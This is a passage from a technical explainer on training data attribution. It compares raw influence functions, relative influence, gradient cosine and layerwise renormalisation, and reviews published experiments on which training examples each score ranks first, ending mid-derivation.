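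When the weight of $z_i$ changes by $\varepsilon$, the loss on an input $z$ changes by $-\varepsilon\,g(z)^\top F^{-1}g_i$. Squaring and averaging gives

$$\varepsilon^2\,g_i^\top F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(z)g(z)^\top\big]\,F^{-1}g_i=\varepsilon^2\,g_i^\top F^{-1}g_i.$$

The expectation in the middle is $F$ itself, which cancels one of the two inverses. What is left is $\varepsilon^2$ times the example's self-influence, so the cap allows $|\varepsilon|$ to be at most $\delta/\sqrt{\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_i)}$. The resulting score is $\ell$-relative influence:

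$$\frac{\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_i)}}=\|\phi_{\text{test}}\|\,\cos(\phi_{\text{test}},\phi_i).$$

Here $\phi=H^{-1/2}g$ is the curvature-adjusted gradient, whose length is the square root of self-influence. The division keeps the cosine and removes the training example's adjusted length, which is the only part of the score that depends on the training example but not on the test input.

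In the earlier calculation with adjusted gradients $a$, $b$ and $o$, ranking by absolute cosine cuts the share of test directions for which $o$ comes first from about 94% to 22%. Example $a$, which never came first before, now does so for about 38%. Example $o$ still comes first when the test gradient points roughly along it. After the norm is divided out, an outlier ranks first only when it is the training example best aligned with the test input.

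In papers, "relative influence" often refers to only one of the two versions. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey defines it with $\|H^{-1}g_i\|$, while Hanawa and colleagues define it as the cosine of the adjusted gradients.

### Gradient cosine

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix makes both denominators the norm of the training gradient, and both scores become the gradient cosine times the norm of the test gradient. The cosine then measures how much the test loss falls when the parameters move a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the training example's loss fastest.

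Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, reached the same formula while looking for a measure of how similar two inputs are to a network. Suppose that one adjusts the parameters just enough to change the network's output $f$ at an input $x$ by $\varepsilon$. The shortest adjustment is $\varepsilon\,\nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, and it changes the output at another input $x'$ by

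$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla f(x')^\top\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

If this number is close to $\varepsilon$, the network can hardly change its answer for one input without changing it for the other. The measure is not symmetric in $x$ and $x'$, so Charpiat and colleagues also define a symmetric version, the cosine, which divides by the product of the two norms.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* applies the same argument to losses by measuring how the test loss changes when a small step lowers the training example's loss by a fixed amount. This score divides by the squared norm, which overcorrects. It equals the cosine divided by $\|g_i\|$, up to a factor of the test gradient's length, so of two equally aligned examples, the one with the shorter gradient ranks higher. An example that the model already fits almost perfectly would rank as very influential, because lowering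 its loss by the fixed amount takes a very large step. The paper's experiments use the symmetric cosine, which avoids this problem.

Charpiat and colleagues take gradients of the output rather than the loss. They argue that when a network has converged on noisy labels, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output points in random directions that reflect the leftover noise. In two-class logistic regression, the gradient of the model's weighted sum $\theta^\top x$ is $x$, and the gradient of the loss is $(p-y)\,x$. Normalising the loss gradient removes the size of the residual $p-y$ but keeps its sign, so the cosine between two examples' gradients is $\cos(x,x')$ if their labels agree and $-\cos(x,x')$ if they don't.

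That formula does not contain the trained parameters, so two logistic regressions on the same features, one well trained and one with random parameters, would give identical rankings for a test input with a given label. Relative influence still depends on the parameters, because the Hessian weights each example by $p(1-p)$.

With more than two classes, Hanawa and colleagues show that the gradient cosine for logistic regression is

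$$\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x'),$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the two residual vectors. The model now matters through the pattern of its errors, meaning which wrong classes it gives probability to. The first factor can be negative only when the labels differ, which Hanawa and colleagues use to explain why the top-ranked example so often belongs to the test input's class.

### Unit-length gradients

Hammoudeh and Lowd give a rule that works for any estimator built from gradients, which is to replace each gradient with a vector of length 1 in the same direction. They call this renormalisation. For the influence function it gives

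$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i}{\|g_i\|},$$

without the norm of the test gradient, which cannot affect the ranking.

This score also corresponds to a cap. Changing an example's weight by $\varepsilon$ applies a push of $\varepsilon g_i$ to the parameters, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they give way. Relative influence limits how far the parameters or the predictions move, whereas the unit-gradient score limits the strength of the push. Some of the training example's length therefore survives:

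$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i}{\|g_i\|}=\|\phi_{\text{test}}\|\,\cos(\phi_{\text{test}},\phi_i)\,\frac{\|\phi_i\|}{\|g_i\|}.$$

The last factor is how much curvature stretches the gradient. It is large for gradients along nearly flat directions, where the gradients of unusual examples tend to lie. An outlier therefore still has an advantage from the unusual direction of its gradient, though no longer from its high loss.

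For TracInCP, which has no Hessian, the rule gives a true cosine at each of the $k$ checkpoints:

$$\sum_{c=1}^{k}\eta_c\,\cos\!\big(\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta_c),\,\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_c)\big).$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd call this sum gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS. Here the test gradient's norm matters because it differs between checkpoints. It tends to be largest early in training and at checkpoints where the model's prediction conflicts with its final one. Dividing it out gives more weight to checkpoints where the model already predicts the final label confidently, and stops any single checkpoint from dominating the sum.

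Hammoudeh and Lowd's stated aim was to remove the low-loss penalty. Dividing by the residual norm alone would be enough for that, and in the last layer it would cancel $\|r\|$ and leave the representation norm $\|f\|$ in the score. They preferred to divide by the full gradient norm, partly because this also corrects for the other sources of variation in gradient length, and partly because most software returns gradients for the parameters and not for the network's output. When they compared the two methods on planted examples, neither was consistently better.

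Dividing by a single norm for the whole gradient has its own weakness, because gradient size varies between a network's layers. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained small residual networks to tell photographs of aeroplanes from birds, with planted images that made the network misclassify any aeroplane carrying a certain pattern. In the gradient of a test image under attack, the first convolutional layer and the final linear layer made up more than half of the norm, though together they held only about 0.04% of the parameters. By their estimate, this gives the parameters in those two layers more than 2,000 times the average weight of the others. Which of the two layers dominated depended on the pattern.

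Their remedy is to split each gradient by layer and scale each piece to length 1. Without a Hessian, the score at each checkpoint becomes a sum of cosines, one per layer. Suppose a training and a test gradient both have length 10 in one layer, where they are at right angles, and length 1 in another, where they point the same way. The ordinary cosine is $1/101$, or about 0.01, which barely reflects the match in the second layer. The average of the two layerwise cosines is 0.5. The drawback is that a layer whose gradients are mostly noise counts as much as any other.

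Some work on language models rescales each parameter's gradient separately. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares raw gradients, unit-length gradients and Adam-adjusted gradients as three separate ways of representing an example. Adam is an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients.

### How the denominators disagree

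The scores differ in what they hold equal across training examples, and a model with two parameters shows the consequences. Its Hessian is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1, so the loss curves sharply in the first parameter and is nearly flat in the second. One training example has gradient $(1,0)$, another has $(0,1)$, and the test gradient is $(1,1)$.

| Score | Held equal across examples | Steep example | Flat example | Ratio |
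|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw influence | Change in weight | 0.1 | 10 | 1 to 100 |
| Unit-gradient influence | Push on the parameters | 0.1 | 10 | 1 to 100 |
| $\ell$-relative influence | Change in the predictions | 0.32 | 3.2 | 1 to 10 |
| $\theta$-relative influence | Distance the parameters move | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Gradient cosine | Distance moved along the gradient | 0.71 | 0.71 | tie |

The unit-gradient score changes nothing here, because both gradients already have length 1. The difference between the two examples comes entirely from curvature. Dividing by root self-influence removes part of that difference by capping how much each example can change the model's predictions. The example in the flat direction can still move the parameters ten times as far as the one in the steep direction, because moving along a flat direction hardly changes the model's output. Capping the distance the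 parameters move removes the rest of the difference.

A small change to the test input can make these scores differ in how they rank the examples, not only in size. With a test gradient of $(2,1)$, the steep example ranks first by $\theta$-relative influence and by gradient cosine, with twice the flat example's score in both cases. The flat example still ranks first by the other three scores.

The choice of units also affects some of these scores. Suppose that the second parameter multiplies a length, and the length is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres. To keep every prediction the same, the parameter becomes a tenth of its former size, which makes its gradients ten times as large and its curvature a hundred times as large. Both diagonal entries of the Hessian are now 10, the flat example's gradient is $(0,10)$ and the original test gradient is $(1,10)$. Raw influence and $\ell$-relative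 influence do not change. Under $\theta$-relative influence and gradient cosine, the tie becomes a lead of 10 to 1 for the flat example. Its lead under the unit-gradient score shrinks from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10.

Of the normalised scores, only the one based on self-influence therefore depends on the model's predictions and not on how its parameters are written. Neural networks can also have different parameters but identical predictions. If each hidden unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged but shifts the two layers' gradient norms in opposite directions. In a network without bias terms, computing a separate cosine for each layer cancels this rescaling, while computing a single cosine over the whole gradient does not.

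### What each score costs to compute

Computing raw influence requires approximating $H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$ once per test input. Both forms of relative influence also require approximating $H^{-1}g_i$ for every training example, because their denominators contain either $H^{-1}g_i$ or $g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that one such approximation can take up to several hours for a deep network. Even at one minute each, 50,000 training examples would take about 35 days.

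Barshan and colleagues avoid this by treating the Hessian as a set of separate blocks, following an approximation called K-FAC, and calculating all the denominators in advance. They then need to store only one number for each training example, which they can reuse for every later test input. Their experiments include an image classifier trained on tens of thousands of photographs, so Hammoudeh and Lowd, who call relative influence computationally intractable, understate this work when they write that its inventors evaluated it on only a few hundred training examples. But the image classifier had only 24,234 parameters, and for a larger network that classifies surnames, Barshan and colleagues used only the last layer. Each approximate denominator also adds its own error, which can move an example up or down the ranking.

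The unit-gradient score takes almost no more compute than raw influence, because a gradient's norm is easy to compute once the gradient is known. The same is true of the layerwise version. Gradient cosine doesn't use the Hessian, and GAS repeats the cosine calculation at every checkpoint.

These difficulties help explain why gradient cosine is so common in work on large models, even though it ignores curvature. *Influcoder* (2026) describes a method that trains a small text encoder to reproduce a language model's influence rankings. The method leaves out the inverse Hessian because estimating it can be unstable, and it replaces the dot product with a cosine so that samples with large gradient norms don't get too much weight.

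### Whether a normalised score still measures influence

Deleting any example changes its weight by $-1/n$. A normalised score corresponds to a different weight change for each example, so it no longer estimates how deleting the example would change the test loss. For logistic regression, the earlier table includes two examples whose input has length 10. One is correctly classified and has a gradient norm of 0.0005, and the other is misclassified and has a gradient norm of 10. If they have the same input and opposite labels, their cosines with any test gradient are equal in size and opposite in sign. But to first order, deleting the misclassified example would change the test loss 22,026 times as much as deleting the other.

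More accurate estimates of deletion also correct the raw score in the opposite direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a cheap remedy for the underestimate that comes from keeping the removed example in the curvature. For logistic regression, their correction multiplies each example's estimated effect by

$$\frac{1}{1-h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the leverage. A leverage of 0.5 doubles the estimate and a leverage of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. In the income survey everyone's leverage is one fifth, so the factor is 1.25. The predicted rise in test loss when the top earner leaves goes from 800 to 1,000, against a true figure of 1,200.

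Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on five data sets of images, text and sound, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitting a logistic regression each time. Their estimates followed the true effects closely, while the ordinary ones usually fell short. The gap was widest when the model had many parameters for the number of examples, and it closed under a strong penalty on large parameters. At least in logistic regression, then, the usual error of the influence function is to make high-leverage examples look less important than they are, and dividing by their size would make the estimate of deletion worse. (Both rescaled and relative influence go by the abbreviation RIF, although they treat these examples in opposite ways.)

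Normalising can also discard self-influence information, which engineers use to find wrong labels. *dattri* (2024), a paper on a software library for data attribution, points out that the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1. Gradient cosine therefore gives every training example the same self-influence. The $\ell$-relative score as Barshan and colleagues define it avoids this problem because it divides only by the training example's size. An example's score on itself is then the square root of its self-influence, which keeps the ranking the same. The $\theta$-relative score does not preserve the ranking. In the two-parameter model above, the steep and flat examples both score 1 on themselves, although their self-influences are 0.1 and 10.

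Barshan and colleagues defend normalising by arguing that an explanation should be specific. Someone who asks why a model read one image as a 3 learns little from a training example that affects hundreds of unrelated images just as much, even if that example has the largest effect on this one. They also argue that showing the same misclassified example for many different inputs gives users no reason to trust the model. They therefore want to report an example's local influence relative to its global influence.

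One can measure that ratio by deleting an example and retraining. Barshan and colleagues show that $\theta$-relative influence approximates the change in test loss after leave-one-out retraining divided by the distance the parameters moved. The $\ell$-relative version approximates, up to a constant, the change in test loss divided by the overall change in losses on the training set. A normalised score therefore still predicts a result of retraining, but it does not measure the size of the effect. Deleting an example with a ratio near the maximum may change the test loss by an amount too small to detect.

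Hammoudeh and Lowd rank such examples highly for a different reason. The examples may belong to an influential group whose members keep one another's losses low. Deleting one member changes little, but the direction of its gradient can still reveal the group. This argument is good when such a group exists, but a high cosine can't show that it does. A single easy example that resembles the test input may score as well as a group member, and only removing the whole set would distinguish them.

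The dispute is therefore largely about what the ranking is for. Changing a prediction by deleting one example requires the raw score or, better, the rescaled one, while finding the training data that resembles the test input in the model's terms requires a cosine. Barshan and colleagues say that no absolute comparison is possible, and that a data scientist whose training set contains spurious samples may well want to see both lists.

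## Which examples the rankings select

Several researchers have ranked training examples by influence for hundreds or thousands of test inputs. On small models, a limited set of examples that the model fits badly keeps ranking highest by raw influence. Dividing by the norm usually changes this, but it hardly helped on one widely used photograph dataset, so large norms cannot be the whole explanation.

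### How often the same examples come first

Barshan and colleagues ranked the training data for 10,000 test inputs on each of two models. A logistic regression trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) classified 92% of the test images correctly. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes such as "dog" and "truck") classified 73% correctly. For each score, they counted how many different training examples reached the top of a ranking and averaged the probabilities that the model gave to those examples' labels.

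| Model and score | Distinct examples in first place | Distinct examples in the top five | Mean probability, first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, raw influence | 2,704 | 4,984 | 0.168 |
| MNIST, $\theta$-relative influence | 8,582 | 29,317 | 0.929 |
| MNIST, $\ell$-relative influence | 8,776 | 30,431 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10, raw influence | 2,279 | 4,869 | 0.431 |
| CIFAR-10, $\theta$-relative influence | 8,264 | 26,381 | 0.918 |
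| CIFAR-10, $\ell$-relative influence | 8,336 | 26,550 | 0.931 |

If the top example for each test digit were a random draw from MNIST's 60,000 training images, about 9,200 different images would rank first for at least one digit. Relative influence ranks close to that many different images first, and raw influence ranks far fewer. Under raw influence, more than 90% of training images never appear in a top-five list, and those that do appear in about ten lists on average.

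Still, the ranking does depend on the test input, since each of those 2,704 digits comes first for only 3.7 test images on average. Some digits may come first much more often than that. In one of Barshan and colleagues' illustrations, the same badly fitted digit comes first for a whole row of different test digits.

The mean probability for the digits is 0.168, not far above the 0.1 that a random guess among ten digits would give, and most of the top-ranked digits that Barshan and colleagues show are misclassified. For the photographs the mean is 0.431, which can still be the highest of ten probabilities, so many of the top-ranked photographs are probably images that the network classifies with low confidence rather than clear mistakes. Both means count each example once, however many test inputs it ranks first for, so they don't show how badly the models fit the examples that rank first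 most often.

In Barshan and colleagues' example of two classes in the plane, raw influence always ranks the outlier or one of five other badly fitted points first, whatever the test position. Relative influence ranks the outlier first in a smaller region, and 65 other points each rank first in some part of the remaining area.

The geometry of the dot product explains why so few training examples rank first. Each example's parameter shift, $H^{-1}g_i$, is a point in parameter space, and the highest score for a test input goes to the point furthest in the direction of the test gradient. That point is always a corner of the smallest convex shape that encloses all the points, so an example inside the shape cannot rank first for any test input. In two or three dimensions, even a large set of points has few corners, and these tend to be outliers. Dividing each shift by its length puts all the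 points on a circle or a sphere, where every point is a corner and ranks first for some direction of the test gradient.

The digit model has thousands of parameters, and in that many dimensions nearly every example can be a corner without any division. This may be why thousands of digits ranked first rather than six. The examples with the longest shifts still tend to rank first for the largest share of test inputs.

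### What the selected examples look like

Barshan and colleagues also trained a network to predict a surname's language from its letters, using 20,000 names from 18 languages. They computed scores from the last layer only. For the test name Vasyukov, which the network correctly classified as Russian, the six highest raw scores went to Tokovoi, Nasikan, Bakai, Mihailutsa, Jugai and Mikhailutsa. All six are labeled Russian, but the network misclassified them as Japanese. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov, Tzarakov, Tzayukov, Haryukov and Tsarakov. These names all end in "kov", like the test name, and the network classified them correctly.

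The last-layer gradient explains the first list, which looks arbitrary. Giving more weight to a Russian name that the network misclassifies as Japanese moves the last layer towards "Russian" and away from "Japanese". That lowers the loss on many Russian names, including Vasyukov. The six names may well have helped with this prediction, but they would have helped with most other Russian names too, so the user learns nothing specific to Vasyukov from them. The second list shows the ending that the network may have used.

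Relative influence can also help explain a misclassification. When the CIFAR-10 network mistook a red truck for a car, the top examples included several red cars of similar shape and shade. The rankings overlap somewhat with a search for images with similar pixels, which needs no model. On the digits, between 26% and 35% of the examples with the highest relative influence were also among the test image's nearest neighbours in pixel distance, but on the photographs the overlap was below 6%. For raw influence it was below 3% on both.

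Barshan and colleagues judged by eye which lists were more intuitive, and say a proper comparison of the methods would need a large user study. Later inspections have had the same limitation. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* compares the top ten training images for a single test image. The influence function returned atypical images that looked like outliers or had high loss, while gradient cosine returned visually similar ones. In *Influence functions*, a master's thesis at Vilnius University, Balkytė (2022) looked at the top three images for several networks trained on CIFAR-10. Relative influence gave more understandable examples on a shallow network, but neither method did on the deeper EfficientNet and ResNet-50.

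*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) measured the repetition on a network that tells dogs from fish, by comparing each method's lists of top examples for pairs of test images. The methods included datamodels, which trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a linear formula that predicts the result on a test input from the examples in each subset. With lists of ten, the measured overlap corresponds to nearly three shared examples per pair for raw influence, just under two for datamodels and about one for relative influence.

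The examples that appeared in the most lists generally had high loss. The two most frequent images for each of raw influence, TracIn and datamodels were hard to classify even for a person. Datamodels use no gradients, so a large gradient norm cannot inflate their scores directly. Their agreement with the gradient methods suggests that some odd examples do affect many predictions, which would explain part of the repetition. However, this evidence comes from one small data set with two classes, and the datamodel lists had less repetition than the raw influence lists.

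### Whether the top example has the right class

Hanawa and colleagues replaced inspection by eye with two automatically scored tests. In the identical class test, a ranking passes for a test input if the top-ranked training example has the label that the model predicted for that input. For example, if the model predicts "cat" and the top-ranked example is labelled "dog", the ranking fails.

The identical subclass test is harder. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two new ones, so that cats, frogs and lorries might all belong to class A, and trained the model on the new labels alone. For each correctly classified test input, a ranking passes if its top example comes from the same original class. Because the training labels no longer distinguish cats from frogs, a ranking can pass reliably only if the score reflects the content of the images. The models' internal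 representations partly separated the original classes, though only vaguely on the photographs.

They ran both tests on six data sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, two collections of short texts and two tables of measurements. They used a logistic regression and a small network for each data set, and added MobileNetV2, a network with 2.2 million parameters, for CIFAR-10. None of the other models had more than about 31,000 parameters. They trained each model on a random subset of between 423 and 6,000 examples, ranked that subset for 500 test inputs, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The influence function took too long to compute on MobileNetV2, so the averages for the influence function exclude that network.

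| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| $\ell$-relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Last-layer features, dot product | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Last-layer features, cosine | 0.888 | 0.636 |

The influence function passes the class test 37.2% of the time on average, but the rate is 53% for the logistic regressions and only 21% for the networks. A training example picked at random would pass about 17% of the time, averaged over data sets with four to ten classes, so the rate for the networks is hardly better than chance.

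One text collection consists of news headlines. For a headline about John Kerry widening his lead in a Californian poll, the top-ranked example under the influence function was a report on the death of a Greek judo competitor, labeled "Sports". Under gradient cosine, it was another poll on the same election.

People usually read more than one example, so Hanawa and colleagues also measured how often all ten highest-ranked examples had the predicted label. The rate for the influence function was at most 24% on any model and close to zero on most, while the rate for gradient cosine was never below 84%.

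Gradient cosine scores almost perfectly on the class test because its residual factor favours examples with the same label. This result is less impressive than it looks, since picking any training example with the predicted label, whatever the image, would score 1.00. Matching the label is not enough on the subclass test, where picking at random within the predicted class would score about 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Gradient cosine scored 0.43 with the small network and 0.54 with MobileNetV2. Its rankings therefore reflect some of the content of the photographs, but for about half of the test images the top example comes from the wrong subclass.

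### The norms of the selected examples

To see why some scores did badly, Hanawa and colleagues plotted the norms of all the training examples for the small CIFAR-10 network and the norms of those that ranked first in the class test. They used the length of the curvature-adjusted gradient for the influence function and the length of the plain gradient for the gradient dot product. Very large norms were rare in the training set, but every example that either score ranked first had one. The same few images ranked first for test images of many different classes. Gradient cosine did not favor examples with large norms.

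This is direct evidence for the mechanism the formula predicts. But large norms alone do not determine whether the top example has the right class. On this network, the gradient dot product passed the class test 71% of the time and the influence function only 10%, although both ranked examples with some of the longest gradients first. In the dot product too, the signs of the residuals favour examples with the test input's label, but the inverse Hessian can undo this effect.

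Representation norms can cause a similar problem. Hanawa and colleagues scored training examples by the similarity of their last-layer features to those of the test input, without using gradients or labels. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the dot product of these features passed the class test 20% of the time and the cosine 78%. This network's last hidden layer has only 16 features, so the feature vectors of two images can differ in few directions, and their norms may easily decide the ranking. The difference was even larger for a network trained on one of the tabular datasets, where the dot product passed 17% of the time and the cosine 97%.

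With MobileNetV2, both the dot product and the cosine passed 100% of the time. On the two text collections, the dot product did slightly better than the cosine, with 93% against 89% on one and 89% against 85% on the other. Variation in representation norm is therefore harmless in some networks, presumably because the classes are far enough apart in feature space that a long vector from the wrong class still has a small dot product with the test input.

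MobileNetV2 also helps separate the effect of the representation norm from that of the residual. The dot product of its features passed every time, but the dot product of its gradients passed only 26% of the time, while gradient cosine passed 99%. Only the gradients contain the residual, so a ranking by gradients can have a severe norm problem even when the representations have none.

### Why dividing by the norm failed on CIFAR-10

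Dividing out the norms turns the influence function into $\ell$-relative influence and largely repairs it on five of the six data sets. The exception suggests that large norms are not the only cause of failure. The table gives the share of test inputs that passed the class test before and after the division.

| Data | Network, raw | Network, divided | Logistic regression, raw | Logistic regression, divided |
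|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| TREC questions | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| AGNews headlines | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Vehicle measurements | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Segment measurements | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

Excluding CIFAR-10, the average rises from 0.43 to 0.91. On CIFAR-10 it stays close to the chance level of 0.10, so something other than the norm must explain the low score there.

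Influence functions assume a training loss with a single lowest point. The logistic regression has such a loss, yet they fail on it in the same way as on the network, so the shape of the network's loss does not explain the failure. The gradients were informative, since gradient cosine scored 0.99 on the network and 1.00 on the logistic regression. The remaining possible causes are the inverse Hessian itself and the way Hanawa and colleagues computed it.

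They also tested a score that uses the inverse of the Fisher information matrix in place of the inverse Hessian. Its raw version also did poorly on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.20 for both models. Dividing by the norm raised this to 0.93 for the network and 0.99 for logistic regression. In logistic regression, the standard Fisher matrix equals the Hessian, so the two normalised scores should agree if computed exactly. Instead, the Fisher version reached 0.99 and the Hessian version 0.13. Either the Fisher matrix here was a different version, such as one based on the true labels, or the two calculations differed in damping or numerical accuracy. The 0.13 therefore reflects how the score was computed as much as any general property of influence functions.

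Photographs are difficult for this computation because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. Raising the weight of one pixel and lowering that of the next hardly changes any prediction, so the training loss is almost flat in many directions. The inverse Hessian stretches whatever part of a gradient lies along those directions, and that part may be mostly noise. Dividing by the length afterwards doesn't correct this, because the stretching has already changed the vector's direction. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* similarly attributes the poor rankings that influence functions produced in its experiments to badly conditioned Hessians with many small, noisy eigenvalues.

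Heavier damping would limit the stretching. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* shows that relative influence becomes gradient cosine when the damping constant is much larger than the curvature. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the share of matching classes should therefore rise from 0.12 towards 0.99 as damping increases. This might also explain why the two older studies seem to conflict. Barshan and colleagues used a network of similar size and accuracy on the same photographs, with a fairly large damping constant of 0.1. The examples they show for relative influence resemble the test images, but they did not run a class test, so the two results are not directly comparable.

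CIFAR-10 was also unusual because Hanawa and colleagues first trained these models on all the CIFAR-10 training images, since accuracy dropped sharply without this step. They then trained the models further on the 5,000 images they ranked. The parameters therefore depended a good deal on images outside the ranking. This may have contributed to the failure but cannot fully explain it, because gradient cosine worked well on the same models.

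In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) reran the class tests with influence functions restricted to the last layer and got nearly the reverse pattern. Without division by the norm, the influence function passed 10.7% of the time on MNIST, which is again chance, and 83.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a much larger network. They suspect the difference comes from the small number of parameters in the last layer of their MNIST network. A failure rate measured on one small model is weak evidence about another architecture or another way of approximating the Hessian.

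### What a class test can miss

A ranking can fail these tests even if every score in it is accurate. Suppose a model correctly classifies a test photograph as a car but gives some probability to "ship", and misclassifies a training photograph of a truck as a ship. Giving the truck photograph more weight in training lowers the probability of "ship" for images that share its features, which can lower the loss on the car photograph. The truck photograph then has a real, positive influence on the prediction, but the class test counts it as an error if it ranks first.

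The tests compare labels, so wrong labels can also make their results misleading. Suppose a photograph of a car is labeled "truck" and affected how the model classifies cars. A ranking that puts this photograph first for a test car fails the test. The ranking would pass if it instead put first a photograph of a truck labeled "car", although a person would find that an odd explanation.

Hanawa and colleagues designed the class tests to measure an explanation's plausibility, which is whether a user finds it convincing, rather than its faithfulness, which is whether it reflects how the model reached its prediction. They argue that plausibility matters because people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" looks like a mistake even when the prediction is right. This is a good reason not to show such examples to users,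 but it does not mean the estimates behind them are wrong.

The check for faithfulness was much weaker. It compared a trained model's ranking with that of the same model with random parameters. If the two rankings are alike, the score does not depend on what the model learned. The influence function, relative influence and gradient cosine all passed, with correlations close to zero. Passing shows only that the rankings depend on the trained parameters, and a ranking full of numerical noise would also pass.

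Nematov and colleagues found a case in which relative influence, the more plausible method, was less faithful than raw influence. They relabelled text messages in a spam filter's training data according to a simple rule, such as "every French message is spam", and checked that the model had learned it. A faithful explanation for a French test message should consist mostly of French training messages, both those that follow the rule and those that break it. Across three such rules, 76% to 82% of the examples that raw influence returned met the rule's condition, compared with 20% to 30% for relative influence.

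The relevant messages had high loss because some followed the rule and others broke it, so the model could not fit them all well. Dividing by the norm therefore pushed them down the list. On the dog and fish images, relative influence had produced the more relevant-looking lists, with an average similarity to the test image of about 0.7, against 0.5 for raw influence. Both results occur because dividing by the norm lowers the rank of badly fitted examples, whether they are irrelevant to the prediction or responsible for it.

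Yolcu and colleagues measured a similar conflict on a single data set. They mislabeled some of the MNIST training digits, ranked the training data by each method's total absolute score over the test set, and measured how early the mislabeled digits appeared. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the influence function scored 0.991. A gradient similarity that divides by the training example's norm scored 0.030, ranking nearly all the mislabeled digits at the bottom. On the identical class test, the gradient similarity passed 97.9% of the time and the influence function 10.7%.

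## Retraining without the top-ranked examples

Deleting a training example and retraining the model can show how much a prediction depends on that example, which class tests cannot show. In logistic regression, such deletions suggest that the top-ranked examples have unusually broad effects. Neural networks are harder to test this way.

### Deleting one digit from a logistic regression

Barshan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits, drew 100 test images at random, and found the top-ranked training image for each. For each test image, they deleted only that training image, retrained the model to convergence with the same random seeds, and measured the changes. For comparison, they did the same with the test image's nearest neighbour in the training set. The table gives means and standard errors. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared changes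 in training loss.

| Score that chose the deleted image | Change in test loss | Distance the parameters moved | Change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw influence | 0.0106 ± 0.0023 | 0.039 ± 0.003 | 0.879 ± 0.092 |
| $\theta$-relative influence | 0.0084 ± 0.0027 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.080 ± 0.033 |
| $\ell$-relative influence | 0.0086 ± 0.0028 | 0.004 ± 0.002 | 0.068 ± 0.036 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 ± 0.0025 | 0.003 ± 0.001 | 0.044 ± 0.024 |

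Deleting the images ranked highest by raw influence moved the parameters about ten times as far as deleting those ranked highest by relative influence, and changed the training losses more than ten times as much. Both differences are many times their standard errors. The difference in test loss is only 0.0022, less than either standard error, so the averages do not show that the images ranked highest by raw influence mattered more for the test image.

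The effect of the deletion also varies widely across test images. A standard error of 0.0023 over 100 images implies a standard deviation of 0.023, more than twice the mean. A few images therefore probably account for much of the average, and the deletion may have made very little difference for many of the others.

A total of 0.879 spread evenly over 60,000 training images is about 0.0036 each. By that measure, deleting the top image by raw influence changed the loss on the test image about three times as much as it changed the loss on a typical training image. The ratio is about 26 for $\theta$-relative influence and about 27 for the nearest neighbour. A plain search for similar images thus found examples whose effects were as specific as those found by $\theta$-relative influence, though probably smaller.

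However, the total may include the deleted image's own loss. Deleting a badly fitted digit can raise its loss a lot, and a rise of 0.8 on one image would account for most of the 0.879. The distance the parameters moved doesn't depend on which images are in the total, so it is firmer evidence that these images affect the model as a whole.

Another limitation is that Barshan and colleagues deleted only the top-ranked image, so they could not check whether an image further down the list would have had a larger effect. Koh and Liang's 500 deletions did allow that comparison for one misclassified digit, and the measured effects closely matched the estimates.

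### Why the error grows with the gradient

Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, argue that influence functions can overestimate the influence of parts of the training data with large gradients, which pushes the truly influential examples down the ranking.

Some of their evidence comes from a logistic regression on the same handwritten digits, trained by stochastic gradient descent in 5,000 steps of 50 images each. For each of 100 training images, they compared the parameters that the influence function predicted after deleting that image with those produced by retraining without it. The error, measured as the distance between the two, grew linearly with the image's gradient norm. The error of a second estimate, which follows the training steps as TracIn does, also grew linearly with that norm.

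The arithmetic of gradient descent explains the straight line. Suppose that one lowers an example's weight by $\varepsilon$ in a model close to its optimum, and that every step uses all the data with learning rate $\eta$. Each step adds $\eta\varepsilon g_i$ to the displacement of the parameters, and the pull of the training loss multiplies the displacement so far by $I-\eta H$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. If the learning rate is small enough, the total after many steps is

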